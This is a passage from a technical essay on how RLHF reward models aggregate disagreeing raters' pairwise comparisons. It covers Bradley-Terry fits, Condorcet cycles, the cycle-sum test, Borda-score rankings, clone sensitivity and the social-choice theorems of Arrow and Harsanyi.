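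In the Bradley-Terry case it is ordinary entropy, and V(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ. RLHF training solves the same problem when the starting policy π₀ gives every response on a list the same probability, because the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) then equals Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ plus a constant. This is why the trained policy in the opening section matched the split among raters when τ was 1.

For the three groups, the drawback is different. If each rater's utilities are again 2, 1 and 0, every response has the same average. When only a and b are available, the agent chooses a with probability 2/3. It chooses b over c and c over a with the same probability, so it reproduces the whole cycle. This is not a contradiction, because the agent never has to rank one response above another. Instead, it prefers a mixture of two responses to either one alone, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

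The agent's preferences are a poor measure of welfare when everyone gets the same model. The agent prefers mixtures because its preferences assume a planner who can give different responses to different people. If each of the three groups gets its favourite response, average utility is 2. A model that can't tell the groups apart gives them all the same response, or the same lottery over responses, and average utility is then 1 whichever response or lottery it gives.

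That such an agent exists is also weak evidence about the people who produced the data. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that with four or more options, an agent whose cost is −Σᵢ ln xᵢ behaves in ways that no random utility model can match. Feng and colleagues identify one difference: improving an option in a random utility model can only draw people away from the other options, whereas an agent with a suitable cost may choose some other option more often too.

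### The market that matches a pool of raters

There is a kind of market in which shoppers behave just like raters. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev consider consumers with linear preferences, for whom a unit of good i is always worth the same amount vᵢ. Such a consumer spends her whole income on the good with the highest value per euro, vᵢ/pᵢ. Taking logarithms, this is the good with the highest

−ln pᵢ + ln vᵢ

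The first term is the same for everyone and the second varies between people, as in a random utility model. If all incomes are equal, good i's share of spending equals the share of people who pick it. A comparison of a and b corresponds to prices at which every other good is too expensive for anyone to pick. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that the representative consumers of such groups correspond exactly to random utility models of this kind.

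A representative consumer always exists in this market, by Eisenberg's theorem, because linear preferences are homothetic and incomes are fixed. Prices can't shift income between people, and nobody's tastes change as she becomes richer, so the market lacks both of the things that let market demand take almost any form. A pool of raters also lacks both, as long as each rater's weight is the same on every pair. If different raters judge different pairs, their weights shift from one pair to the next, much as the bread farmer's income shifted with the price of bread.

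### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

Two theorems from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, often come up in discussions of RLHF. They concern how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members, whereas the results above describe what pooled choices can look like.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions. The rule must work for every possible list of individual rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person may decide every outcome.

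The standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda score when raters compare every pair equally often, and ranking by Borda score violates the third condition. Suppose three raters rank a first, then b, then c, and two rank b first, then c, then a. Then b wins seven of its ten comparisons and a wins six, so b ranks first. If the two raters move c to last place, a wins eight and ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

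The theorem shows that any general method of ranking for a group must give up at least one of the conditions, though a particular set of raters may still have a sensible group ranking. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from the theorem that decisions can't rest on direct public input, because the conditions that matter depend on the purpose. Some standard conditions for elections, such as never producing a tie, have no clear equivalent for a function that scores responses.

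John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by using more information about each person. In his theorem, people have preferences over lotteries and maximise expected utility, which reveals how much better one option is than another. Someone who is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c values b exactly halfway between them. If she would accept a one in ten chance of a instead, with c otherwise, b is only a tenth of the way up from c. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences also maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

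R(x) = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ(x)

This R can serve as a reward function for any set of raters, even if their majority preferences form a cycle. But as Jackson and Yariv showed, R may not resemble any individual's utility function. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Each rater's utilities have an arbitrary scale, so choosing weights means deciding how one rater's gain compares with another's loss.

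A single reward function for many raters can therefore always be defined, but their comparisons may not determine it. With equal weights, the three groups' utilities of 2, 1 and 0 produce a tie. If the raters who rank a first valued it at 10 instead, a would be the best response, with a total of 11 against 3 for each of the others, but every rater would answer every comparison as before.

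## When one reward function can reproduce pooled comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in reward into win rates, so win rates also determine differences in reward. If x beats y in a share p of comparisons, the reward of x minus the reward of y must equal the log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)). One reward function can reproduce all the pooled comparisons only if, for any x, y and z, the log-odds of x beating z equal the log-odds of x beating y plus the log-odds of y beating z.

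### The cycle-sum test

Write ℓ(x, y) for the log-odds that x beats y, so that ℓ(y, x) = −ℓ(x, y). Take one prompt with a finite list of responses. Suppose that both responses in every compared pair have won at least once, and that the comparisons link all the responses together. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a reward function then fits every win rate exactly if and only if

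ℓ(x₁, x₂) + ℓ(x₂, x₃) + … + ℓ(xₖ, x₁) = 0

for every cycle of compared pairs.

If a reward function fits, each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, so the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can construct a reward function that fits. We can set one response's reward to zero and find any other response's reward by adding up the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs leading to it. Two chains to the same response together form a cycle, so both give the same reward.

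In the opening example of three groups, each step of the cycle has log-odds of ln 2, so the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Pooled data can also fail the test without a Condorcet cycle. If a beats b and b beats c in two thirds of comparisons each, the sum is zero only when a beats c in exactly four fifths. If a beats c in 70% of comparisons, the majorities still rank a above b above c, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits all three win rates.

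Sparse data are easier to fit because n responses and k compared pairs give only k − n + 1 independent cycles to check. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt has no cycles, so it always passes.

Passing the test doesn't show that the reward measures quality. Suppose all raters have the same bias towards answers that sound confident. The log-odds are then differences in quality plus differences in confidence. Both sum to zero around any cycle, so the comparisons still pass. Xing points out that the fitted reward includes this bias.

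### What a failure costs

For the three groups, the best reward function is the constant one from the opening section, which predicts 1/2 for every pair. Compared with predicting the true win rates, this loses

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

nats per comparison, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural. After 100 comparisons, the true win rates typically make the data nearly 290 times as probable as the best reward function does.

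Xing approximates how much loss a single reward function adds when it cannot reproduce the pooled comparisons. The log-odds split into reward differences and a cyclic remainder that no reward can represent. When win rates are close to 1/2, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps the reward differences and discards the remainder, which adds a loss of about one eighth of the remainder's average square. For the three groups, the log-odds are entirely cyclic, so the formula gives (ln 2)²/8, or 0.060, close to the exact 0.057. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar split to build a preference model with a cyclic component alongside a Bradley-Terry reward.

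With three responses and equally frequent pairs, the remainder on each pair is one third of the cycle sum. A fit can therefore reverse an order that every majority supports. In an example from Xing, a beats both b and c with log-odds of 0.4 (a 60% win rate), and b beats c with log-odds of 2 (88%). The sum from a to b to c and back to a is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Removing a third of that from each step turns a's lead of 0.4 over b into a deficit of about 0.27, so the fit ranks b first although a majority prefers a to either b or c. Xing attributes such data to limited attention. Response a may be much better than the others in ways that are hard to notice, so raters choose it only a little more often than chance.

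### Differences between raters that do little harm

Pooling doesn't change the win rates if all raters have the same utility differences between responses. One rater may value every response more than another does by a constant amount, but the constant cancels when two responses are compared, so all raters have the same probability of choosing x over y. The pooled win rates then fit a Bradley-Terry reward exactly.

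One reward function can fit pooled comparisons exactly even when raters disagree. In the Luce model, each rater has a fixed ranking and never makes mistakes, and the rankings vary across raters as if each came from a lottery. The lottery fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its positive weight w, then fills each later place in the same way from the remaining responses. The odds that x is drawn before y are always w(x) to w(y), so the share of raters who prefer x is w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of ln w. If a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a beats b by two to one, b beats c by two to one and a beats c by four to one. The log-odds around the cycle from a to b to c and back to a sum to zero, even though every possible ranking is held by some raters.

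Raters may also share the same utilities but differ in how carefully they choose. Let rater i pick x over y with probability σ(kᵢ(u(x) − u(y))), where kᵢ is higher for more careful raters. k can vary widely between raters. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that k ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. As long as some raters pay attention and nobody deliberately picks the worse response, the pooled win rate rises with u(x) − u(y) and equals 1/2 when the difference is zero. The majority therefore prefers the better response in every pair. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted order is also right, because a better response wins more often against every rival.

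The scale is wrong, however. Suppose half the raters guess and the other half pick a over b nine times in ten. The pooled win rate is 70%, so the log-odds are 0.85 instead of the careful raters' 2.20. If c is as far below b as b is below a, the careful raters pick a over c 81 times in 82. The pooled rate is 74%, with log-odds of 1.07. Doubling the difference in utility raises the pooled log-odds by only about a quarter. The cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.07 = 0.63, so no reward function fits exactly.

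When raters have different utilities, symmetry helps. Let D be u(x) − u(y) for a randomly chosen rater, and let m be its average. Suppose m is positive and D is spread symmetrically around it, so that D and 2m − D have the same distribution. If each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, then, writing E for the average over raters,

p(x, y) = E σ(D) = E σ(2m − D)

> E σ(−D) = 1 − p(x, y)

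The inequality holds because σ is increasing and 2m is positive. So x wins more than half of its comparisons with y, and the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. If the condition holds for every pair, majority preferences follow the order of average utilities, so they can't form a Condorcet cycle.

Even so, the fitted order may differ from the order of average utilities. Suppose response a is worth 5 to half the raters and −2 to the rest, while b is worth 1 to everyone and c is worth 0. The averages are 1.5, 1 and 0, and for every pair the raters' utility differences are symmetric about their mean. Response a beats b in 51.5% of comparisons and c in 55.6%, while b beats c in 73.1%. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.69 for b, 0.49 for a and 0 for c. Response a has the highest average and narrowly beats both b and c, but b gets a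 higher reward because it beats c by a much wider margin.

Another helpful condition is that preferences are single-peaked. Responses can then be lined up, for example from shortest to longest, so that each rater has a favourite and likes responses less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences rule out Condorcet cycles. Take a short, a medium and a long response. Anyone who prefers short to medium must also prefer medium to long, and therefore short to long. So if a majority prefers short to medium, a majority also prefers short to long, which rules out a cycle where short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same argument rules out the opposite cycle. The three groups don't meet the condition because each response is some group's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences the middle of three responses is never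 anyone's last choice.

Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee that the fitted order is right either. In the five-rater example used to illustrate Arrow's theorem, three raters ranked a, b, c and two ranked b, c, a. These preferences are single-peaked along the line a, b, c, and a majority prefers a to b and a to c, but the standard fit puts b first.

Whether any reward function could follow every majority is a separate question from what the standard fit returns. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair is tied, such a function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Checking every set of three responses is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Whichever response wins a comparison between two that aren't neighbours in the longer cycle, the result completes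 a shorter cycle, and repeating this step leads to a cycle of three. If there are no cycles, each response's reward can be the number of rivals it beats.

### Richer embeddings expose more cycles

In a reward model, a language model converts the prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the embedding into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding therefore get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the embedding affects the fit.

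Let p be the true pooled win rate for a pair, and let p̃ be the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The excess loss is what a reward function loses compared with predicting the true win rates. For any reward function built on the embedding, it is exactly

average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y)))

where KL measures how far apart two win rates are. The first term is the information that the embedding discards. The second is a cost of inconsistency, which is zero only if the rewards reproduce the win rates that remain visible. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all the pairs it can't tell apart.

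Suppose an embedding maps a and c to the same point in the three-group example. Response b beats a one third of the time and c two thirds of the time, so its win rate against the merged pair is 1/2. A constant reward fits that rate perfectly, so the whole loss of 0.057 nats comes from information the embedding discards. If the embedding keeps all three responses distinct, it discards nothing, and the whole loss comes from inconsistency in the pooled comparisons.

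Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (λ²/2) · P

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. For a chosen margin δ between 0 and 1/2, P is the probability that three responses drawn at random form a visible cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its pairs. λ is ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)), the log-odds of a majority of 1/2 + δ. The bound applies to reward functions whose predictions are no more extreme than the visible win rates. It holds because reward differences around a cycle add up to zero, so the errors on its three pairs must add up to the cycle sum and can't all be small.

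For the three groups with a fully informative embedding, setting δ to 1/6 gives a bound of 0.012. The actual excess loss on the same basis is 0.038. This is lower than 0.057 because random draws sometimes pair a response with itself. The bound is about a third of the actual loss in this case.

If a richer embedding preserves every distinction that a poorer one makes, e cannot rise. Cycles can become visible as the embedding improves, although the theorem guarantees only that a lower bound on P doesn't fall. For example, no cycles are visible when every response has the same embedding.

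Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated raters and on three real datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). As the embeddings gained dimensions, the discarded information fell and the loss from inconsistency rose. The sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

That last finding must come from the way the rewards are fitted, or in practice from overfitting, rather than from the best possible reward function. With unlimited data, a richer embedding never raises the lowest achievable loss, because a final layer can ignore any extra information. In the experiments on direct preference optimization, for example, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within groups, without refitting them at each dimension. Their split is still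 useful for diagnosis, because a better embedding can reduce the first term but can't remove the minimum loss set by cycles in the true win rates.

Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop that fits both, shifts the responses towards those with higher rewards, and repeats. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The loop settles only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on simulated data.

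### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu, Long and their coauthors also calculated how often Condorcet cycles should occur. Three responses have six possible rankings, and about 6% of all possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle. For longer lists, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a ranking independently. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow a Luce model whose weights stay within fixed bounds. With at least three raters and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

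1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the list of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about adding annotators, but n counts responses, and the number of raters stays fixed.

If three raters each rank the responses independently, with every ranking equally likely, the majority preferences among any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A list of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate triples, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

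The win rates of a Luce population fit a Bradley-Terry reward exactly, so a majority of the whole population prefers whichever response has the higher weight, and these majorities contain no cycles. The theorem's cycles appear because the majority of a small panel can differ from the population's. If two thirds of the population prefer x to y, a panel of three will favour y 26% of the time, but a panel of 101 will do so less than once in a thousand. For a fixed list of responses with unequal weights, adding raters makes cycles disappear.

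One cycle in a long list of responses may also matter little. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. No reward function can match all the majorities, but if all pairs are equally common, the standard fit still ranks the fourth response first.

### Disagreement or difficult comparisons

Pooled data can fail the cycle-sum test because raters disagree or because some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) develops a test to separate these explanations. It starts from individuals whose probability of choosing x over y rises with x's utility, falls with y's and depends on nothing else. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Pooled win rates are collectively rationalizable if they are a weighted average of such individuals' choice probabilities,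 even if the individuals have different utilities.

For three options, this condition is the triangle inequality from the previous section, applied in both directions around the cycle. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c only 60% of the time. One person who finds a and c hard to compare could choose this way. Disagreement alone can't produce these rates, because c beats a 40% of the time and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 2. Disagreement does explain the three groups' choices, but a single person with stable utilities would not produce a Condorcet cycle, however hard the comparisons were. Xing's example of limited attention passes Si's test, since 0.6 + 0.88 + 0.4 is less than 2, so disagreement could have produced the same data.

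For up to six options, the collectively rationalizable win rates are the same as those a random utility model can produce. With seven or more, Si's condition also allows win rates that no random utility model can produce. Si tests the condition by measuring the distance between the observed win rates and the nearest collectively rationalizable ones, then checking whether sampling error could explain that distance.

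Si applied the method to two existing experiments. In one, 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each pair.

| Share of triples that | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| no single Bradley-Terry reward can fit, because a beats b and b beats c but a does not beat c by at least as much | 41.8% | 29.8% |
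| form a Condorcet cycle | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| disagreement alone cannot explain | 0% | 0.1% |

These rates include sampling error, which is considerable with 31 to 40 answers per pair. In one snack cycle, each option beat the next by only 18 votes to 13. But there is separate evidence that people's tastes differed. People in the snack experiment compared each snack with a reference candy ten times. Nine always said they preferred Fruit Snacks to the candy and never said they preferred M&M's to it, while six did the reverse.

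Si's condition fits well even though it is restrictive. For five options, only 4.8% of randomly generated win rates satisfy it. A model of one person who finds some pairs harder to compare than others allows 11.7%, yet it fits both experiments less well.

### Cycles in real feedback

Comparisons of snacks and images are only indirect evidence about language models, but Xing also ran the cycle-sum test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach the observed level less than 1% of the time. One score per model therefore cannot explain all the win rates.

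The misfit was small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits (0.0024 nats) per comparison. A rough correction for noise reduces this to about 0.0009 nats, around one sixtieth of the loss in the three-group example. The statistical evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and no individual cycle stood out.

These results are about scores for whole models, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. Each win rate averages over many prompts, so cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel. Averaging could also create a cycle if different pairs of models received different mixes of prompts or voters. We therefore can't infer from the small loss on Chatbot Arena how large the loss would be for several responses to one prompt.

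Measuring that loss requires several raters to judge every pair among at least three responses. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, collected such data for graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers ranked the outputs of four image generators by comparing them in pairs. The released judgements of individual designers contained no cycles, but the procedure may have removed some, because designers kept choosing until their rankings were settled. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking majority preferences for cycles as well as measuring agreement, to distinguish random answers from a weak shared taste and from groups with opposed but consistent tastes.

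*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports that language models acting as judges had cycle rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4) and 15.3% (Gemini-2.5). A judge answering at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found lower rates for summaries, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples, but each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples, so between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. These figures measure the inconsistency of individual judges, not disagreement between raters.

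Developers may also remove cycles before they train a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects comparisons that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, or gives them less weight. This makes sense when cycles come from careless labels. But if they come from groups of raters who each choose consistently, the pipeline removes evidence of real disagreement, and the cleaned data will fit one reward function better than the raters' own choices did.

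## What the standard fit returns when raters disagree

When no reward function can reproduce the raters' choices, the standard fit still matches the total number of comparisons each response won, though it may get the win rate for every pair wrong. This is why it ranks responses by Borda score when all pairs are compared equally often.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

At the maximum of the log-likelihood, a tiny change in any one reward makes no difference to the fit. Take one prompt and raise r(x) slightly. Each comparison that x won against y contributes log σ(r(x) − r(y)), which rises at the rate 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)). Each comparison that x lost to y contributes log σ(r(y) − r(x)), which falls at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the maximum these effects cancel. If w(x) is the number of comparisons x won and n(x, y) is the number between x and y, then

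w(x) = Σ_y n(x, y) · σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left side is the number of wins in the data, and the right side is the number the fitted reward predicts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. These early authors assumed the Bradley-Terry model had generated the data, but the derivation doesn't need that assumption.

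Of the five raters from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, three rank a first, then b, then c, and two rank b first, then c, then a. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c, so b gets the highest reward even though three of the five raters prefer a.

| | Raters who agree | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a is better than b | 60% | 42% |
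| a is better than c | 60% | 78% |
| b is better than c | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel for each response. Response a wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and its predicted win rates, 42% and 78%, also average 60%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings for a vote on colours and calls the result counterintuitive.

### From total wins to Borda scores

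Suppose all pairs are equally common, and add an imaginary comparison of each response with itself, which counts as half a win. This doesn't affect the ranking. The fitted reward then predicts that x wins a share f(r(x)) of its comparisons, where

f(t) = the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since predicted and observed shares are equal, the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

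Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. Their theorem assumes a finite list of responses, unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward function that can give each response any number.

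The standard fit can include a penalty on large rewards, because otherwise a response that wins every comparison would have no finite best reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with a penalty of strength λ, the observed share of wins for a response x equals the predicted share plus λr(x). This total still increases with r(x), so the fit still ranks responses by their observed share of wins.

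For a rater with a fixed ranking, a response's score is the share of the other responses she ranks below it, and the Borda score is the average of these shares over raters. Halpern and colleagues conclude that this rule favours widely acceptable responses over those backed by a narrower majority. All five raters rank b first or second, while three rank a first and two rank it last.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers apply this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of the three raters who like a best claimed to prefer c to b, b would fall from seven wins to five, and a would rank first with six.

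The result can fail when the reward function is less flexible. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward linear in a fixed set of features can't implement the Borda rule in general, and can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the reward can depend only on length, and every rater ranks a 500-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 110-word answer last. The comparisons with the 500-word answer involve gaps of about 400 words, so they dominate the fit and the reward increases with length. The 110-word answer then scores higher than the 100-word one, even though every rater prefers the 100-word one. Halpern and colleagues report that similar failures occur in richer classes of reward function.

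*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the idealised case of unlimited data, direct preference optimization also ranks responses by Borda score, with τ · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) in place of the reward. The ratio π(x)/π₀(x) measures how much training has raised a response's probability, so a response that was rare before training may remain rare even if it has the highest score.

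The proof in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* shows only that the ratios have the same order as Borda scores, not that they are proportional to them, as the chapter claims. Among the five raters, for example, b wins 3.5 times as many comparisons as c, but training multiplies the odds of b against c by about 4.7 when τ is 1 and by about five million when τ is 0.1. The derivation above also shows that, contrary to the chapter's warning, the link to Borda holds even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, provided that pairs are sampled evenly and each response can have its own reward.

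### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

In the opening example, three equal groups of raters produced a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. The fitted order depends entirely on which of these pairs developers show to raters.

| Pairs in the data | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| a with b, b with c | a, b, c |
| b with c, c with a | b, c, a |
| c with a, a with b | c, a, b |
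| all three, equally often | a tie |

Each of the first three fits reproduces its own data perfectly, but two thirds of raters prefer the response it ranks last to the one it ranks first. Even when no pair is left out, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. If c is compared with a even slightly less often than the other pairs are compared, a comes first, and if slightly more often, a comes last. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change this.

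When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit need not rank responses by their overall share of wins. But if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same source, the fit ranks responses by how often they beat a random draw from that source. The proof above still applies, with a weighted average.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. The first type values responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities. B beats A in 50.2% of comparisons, but A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52% of the time. When C makes up 2% of the responses drawn for comparison and A and B are equally common, the standard fit ranks B first. When C makes up 4%, it ranks A first.

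Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each possible answer, then calculated Borda scores. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer ranked first. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so this is a simulation based on real opinions rather than a test of a reward model.

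### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many near-identical answers. Voting theorists call such options clones, and the Borda rule is sensitive to them.

Suppose developers add a second cautious response, almost identical to c, to the example with three groups. Raters split evenly between the two versions of c and treat them alike in every other comparison. Response b now beats two responses two thirds of the time, while a loses to two responses two thirds of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.17 for b, 0 for both versions of c and −0.17 for a. The three original responses were tied before the near-copy of c was added, and now b wins. Adding a near-copy of a instead would have made c the winner.

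Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, as an added copy of a response gets closer to the original, its reward approaches the original's and its effect on the existing rewards shrinks to zero. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust in this sense and propose a weighted version that is. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

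They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly. In the example with three groups, the tie returns if the original responses have equal weights and the two versions of c split c's weight.

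Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added clones. The averages under the weighted fit barely changed. The researchers added the clones deliberately, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

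With this method, the difficulty becomes measuring how similar responses are. Its guarantee assumes that each rater places similar value on responses whose embeddings are close. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" could have close embeddings but very different value to a patient. The weights also depend on which responses count as possible, and Procaccia and colleagues had to choose that set themselves.

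### New raters, prompts and responses

Kirman's objection that a representative consumer may stop matching its group after a policy change also applies to a fitted reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the sampled raters to a wider population, from the prompts in the data to new ones, and from the responses raters compared to those the language model writes later.

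New raters can change the fitted order even if they want the same things as the old ones. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two types of rater, the first response ranks highest when all three responses are equally common. If both types' utilities stay the same but differences in utility affect raters' choices half as strongly, perhaps because the raters pay less attention, the second response ranks highest.

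For new prompts, Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on the whole dataset, without indicating which criterion the raters had used. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to give harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. On ordinary prompts, the combined model identified the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

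The combined model therefore applied a blend of two criteria to prompts where they conflict, although no rater had been asked to use that blend. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda rule. The experiment is weaker evidence for that exact rule, because their theorem lets each response have its own reward, while the experiment used one network to score every prompt.

Training also changes which responses are common, so a second round of feedback can reverse the ranking from the first even when the same raters give the same answers. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a, b or c, and developers train it with τ = 1 on the rewards fitted to the five raters. It then writes b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. If the developers collect new comparisons between pairs of its responses, a wins 56% of its comparisons and b wins 52%, counting a tie between identical responses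 as half a win. The new fit therefore ranks a first. Response b had ranked first because every rater preferred it to c, which the policy now seldom writes.

### Whether one label per pair restores the majority

Three of the five raters prefer a to either alternative, but the fit puts b first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that real reward models may avoid this problem because of how developers collect data. A second label for each comparison would double the cost, so usually only one rater judges each pair. They prove that if each pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one rater's label, the fit follows the majority whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. The fit also puts first any response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

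With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beat. Among n responses, one that beat all the others has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2. If the labels form a complete ranking, the win counts run from n − 1 down to 0 in ranking order.

The "majority" in this theorem is the single person who judged the pair, and that person may disagree with most of the population. Suppose developers pick one of the five raters at random, independently for each pair. Response a beats each of b and c with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time. Response b always beats c and beats a with probability 0.4, so it wins both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. The fit is therefore more likely to rank b first than to rank a first, even though most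 raters prefer a.

The odds improve if the same person judges all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI project in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses. A rater chosen at random from the five would rank a first with probability 0.6. The fit would then follow that rater's ranking, whether or not the others shared it.

The argument also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose brief, thorough and cautious responses appear for thousands of prompts, with one label for each pair, and raters value them as the five raters value a, b and c. A network that distinguishes responses only by type must give each type a single reward. Across all prompts, the win rates it has to fit are again 60%, 60% and 100%, so it ranks b first. Dong and colleagues study this merging of similar responses, and note that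 most analyses of RLHF as voting assume a fixed list of separate responses. A network could avoid the averaging by memorising the labels for each prompt, but this would help little on new prompts.

Missing comparisons can also affect the ranking. If x was compared only with y and won, and y beat ten other responses, a penalty on large rewards can give y a higher reward than x.

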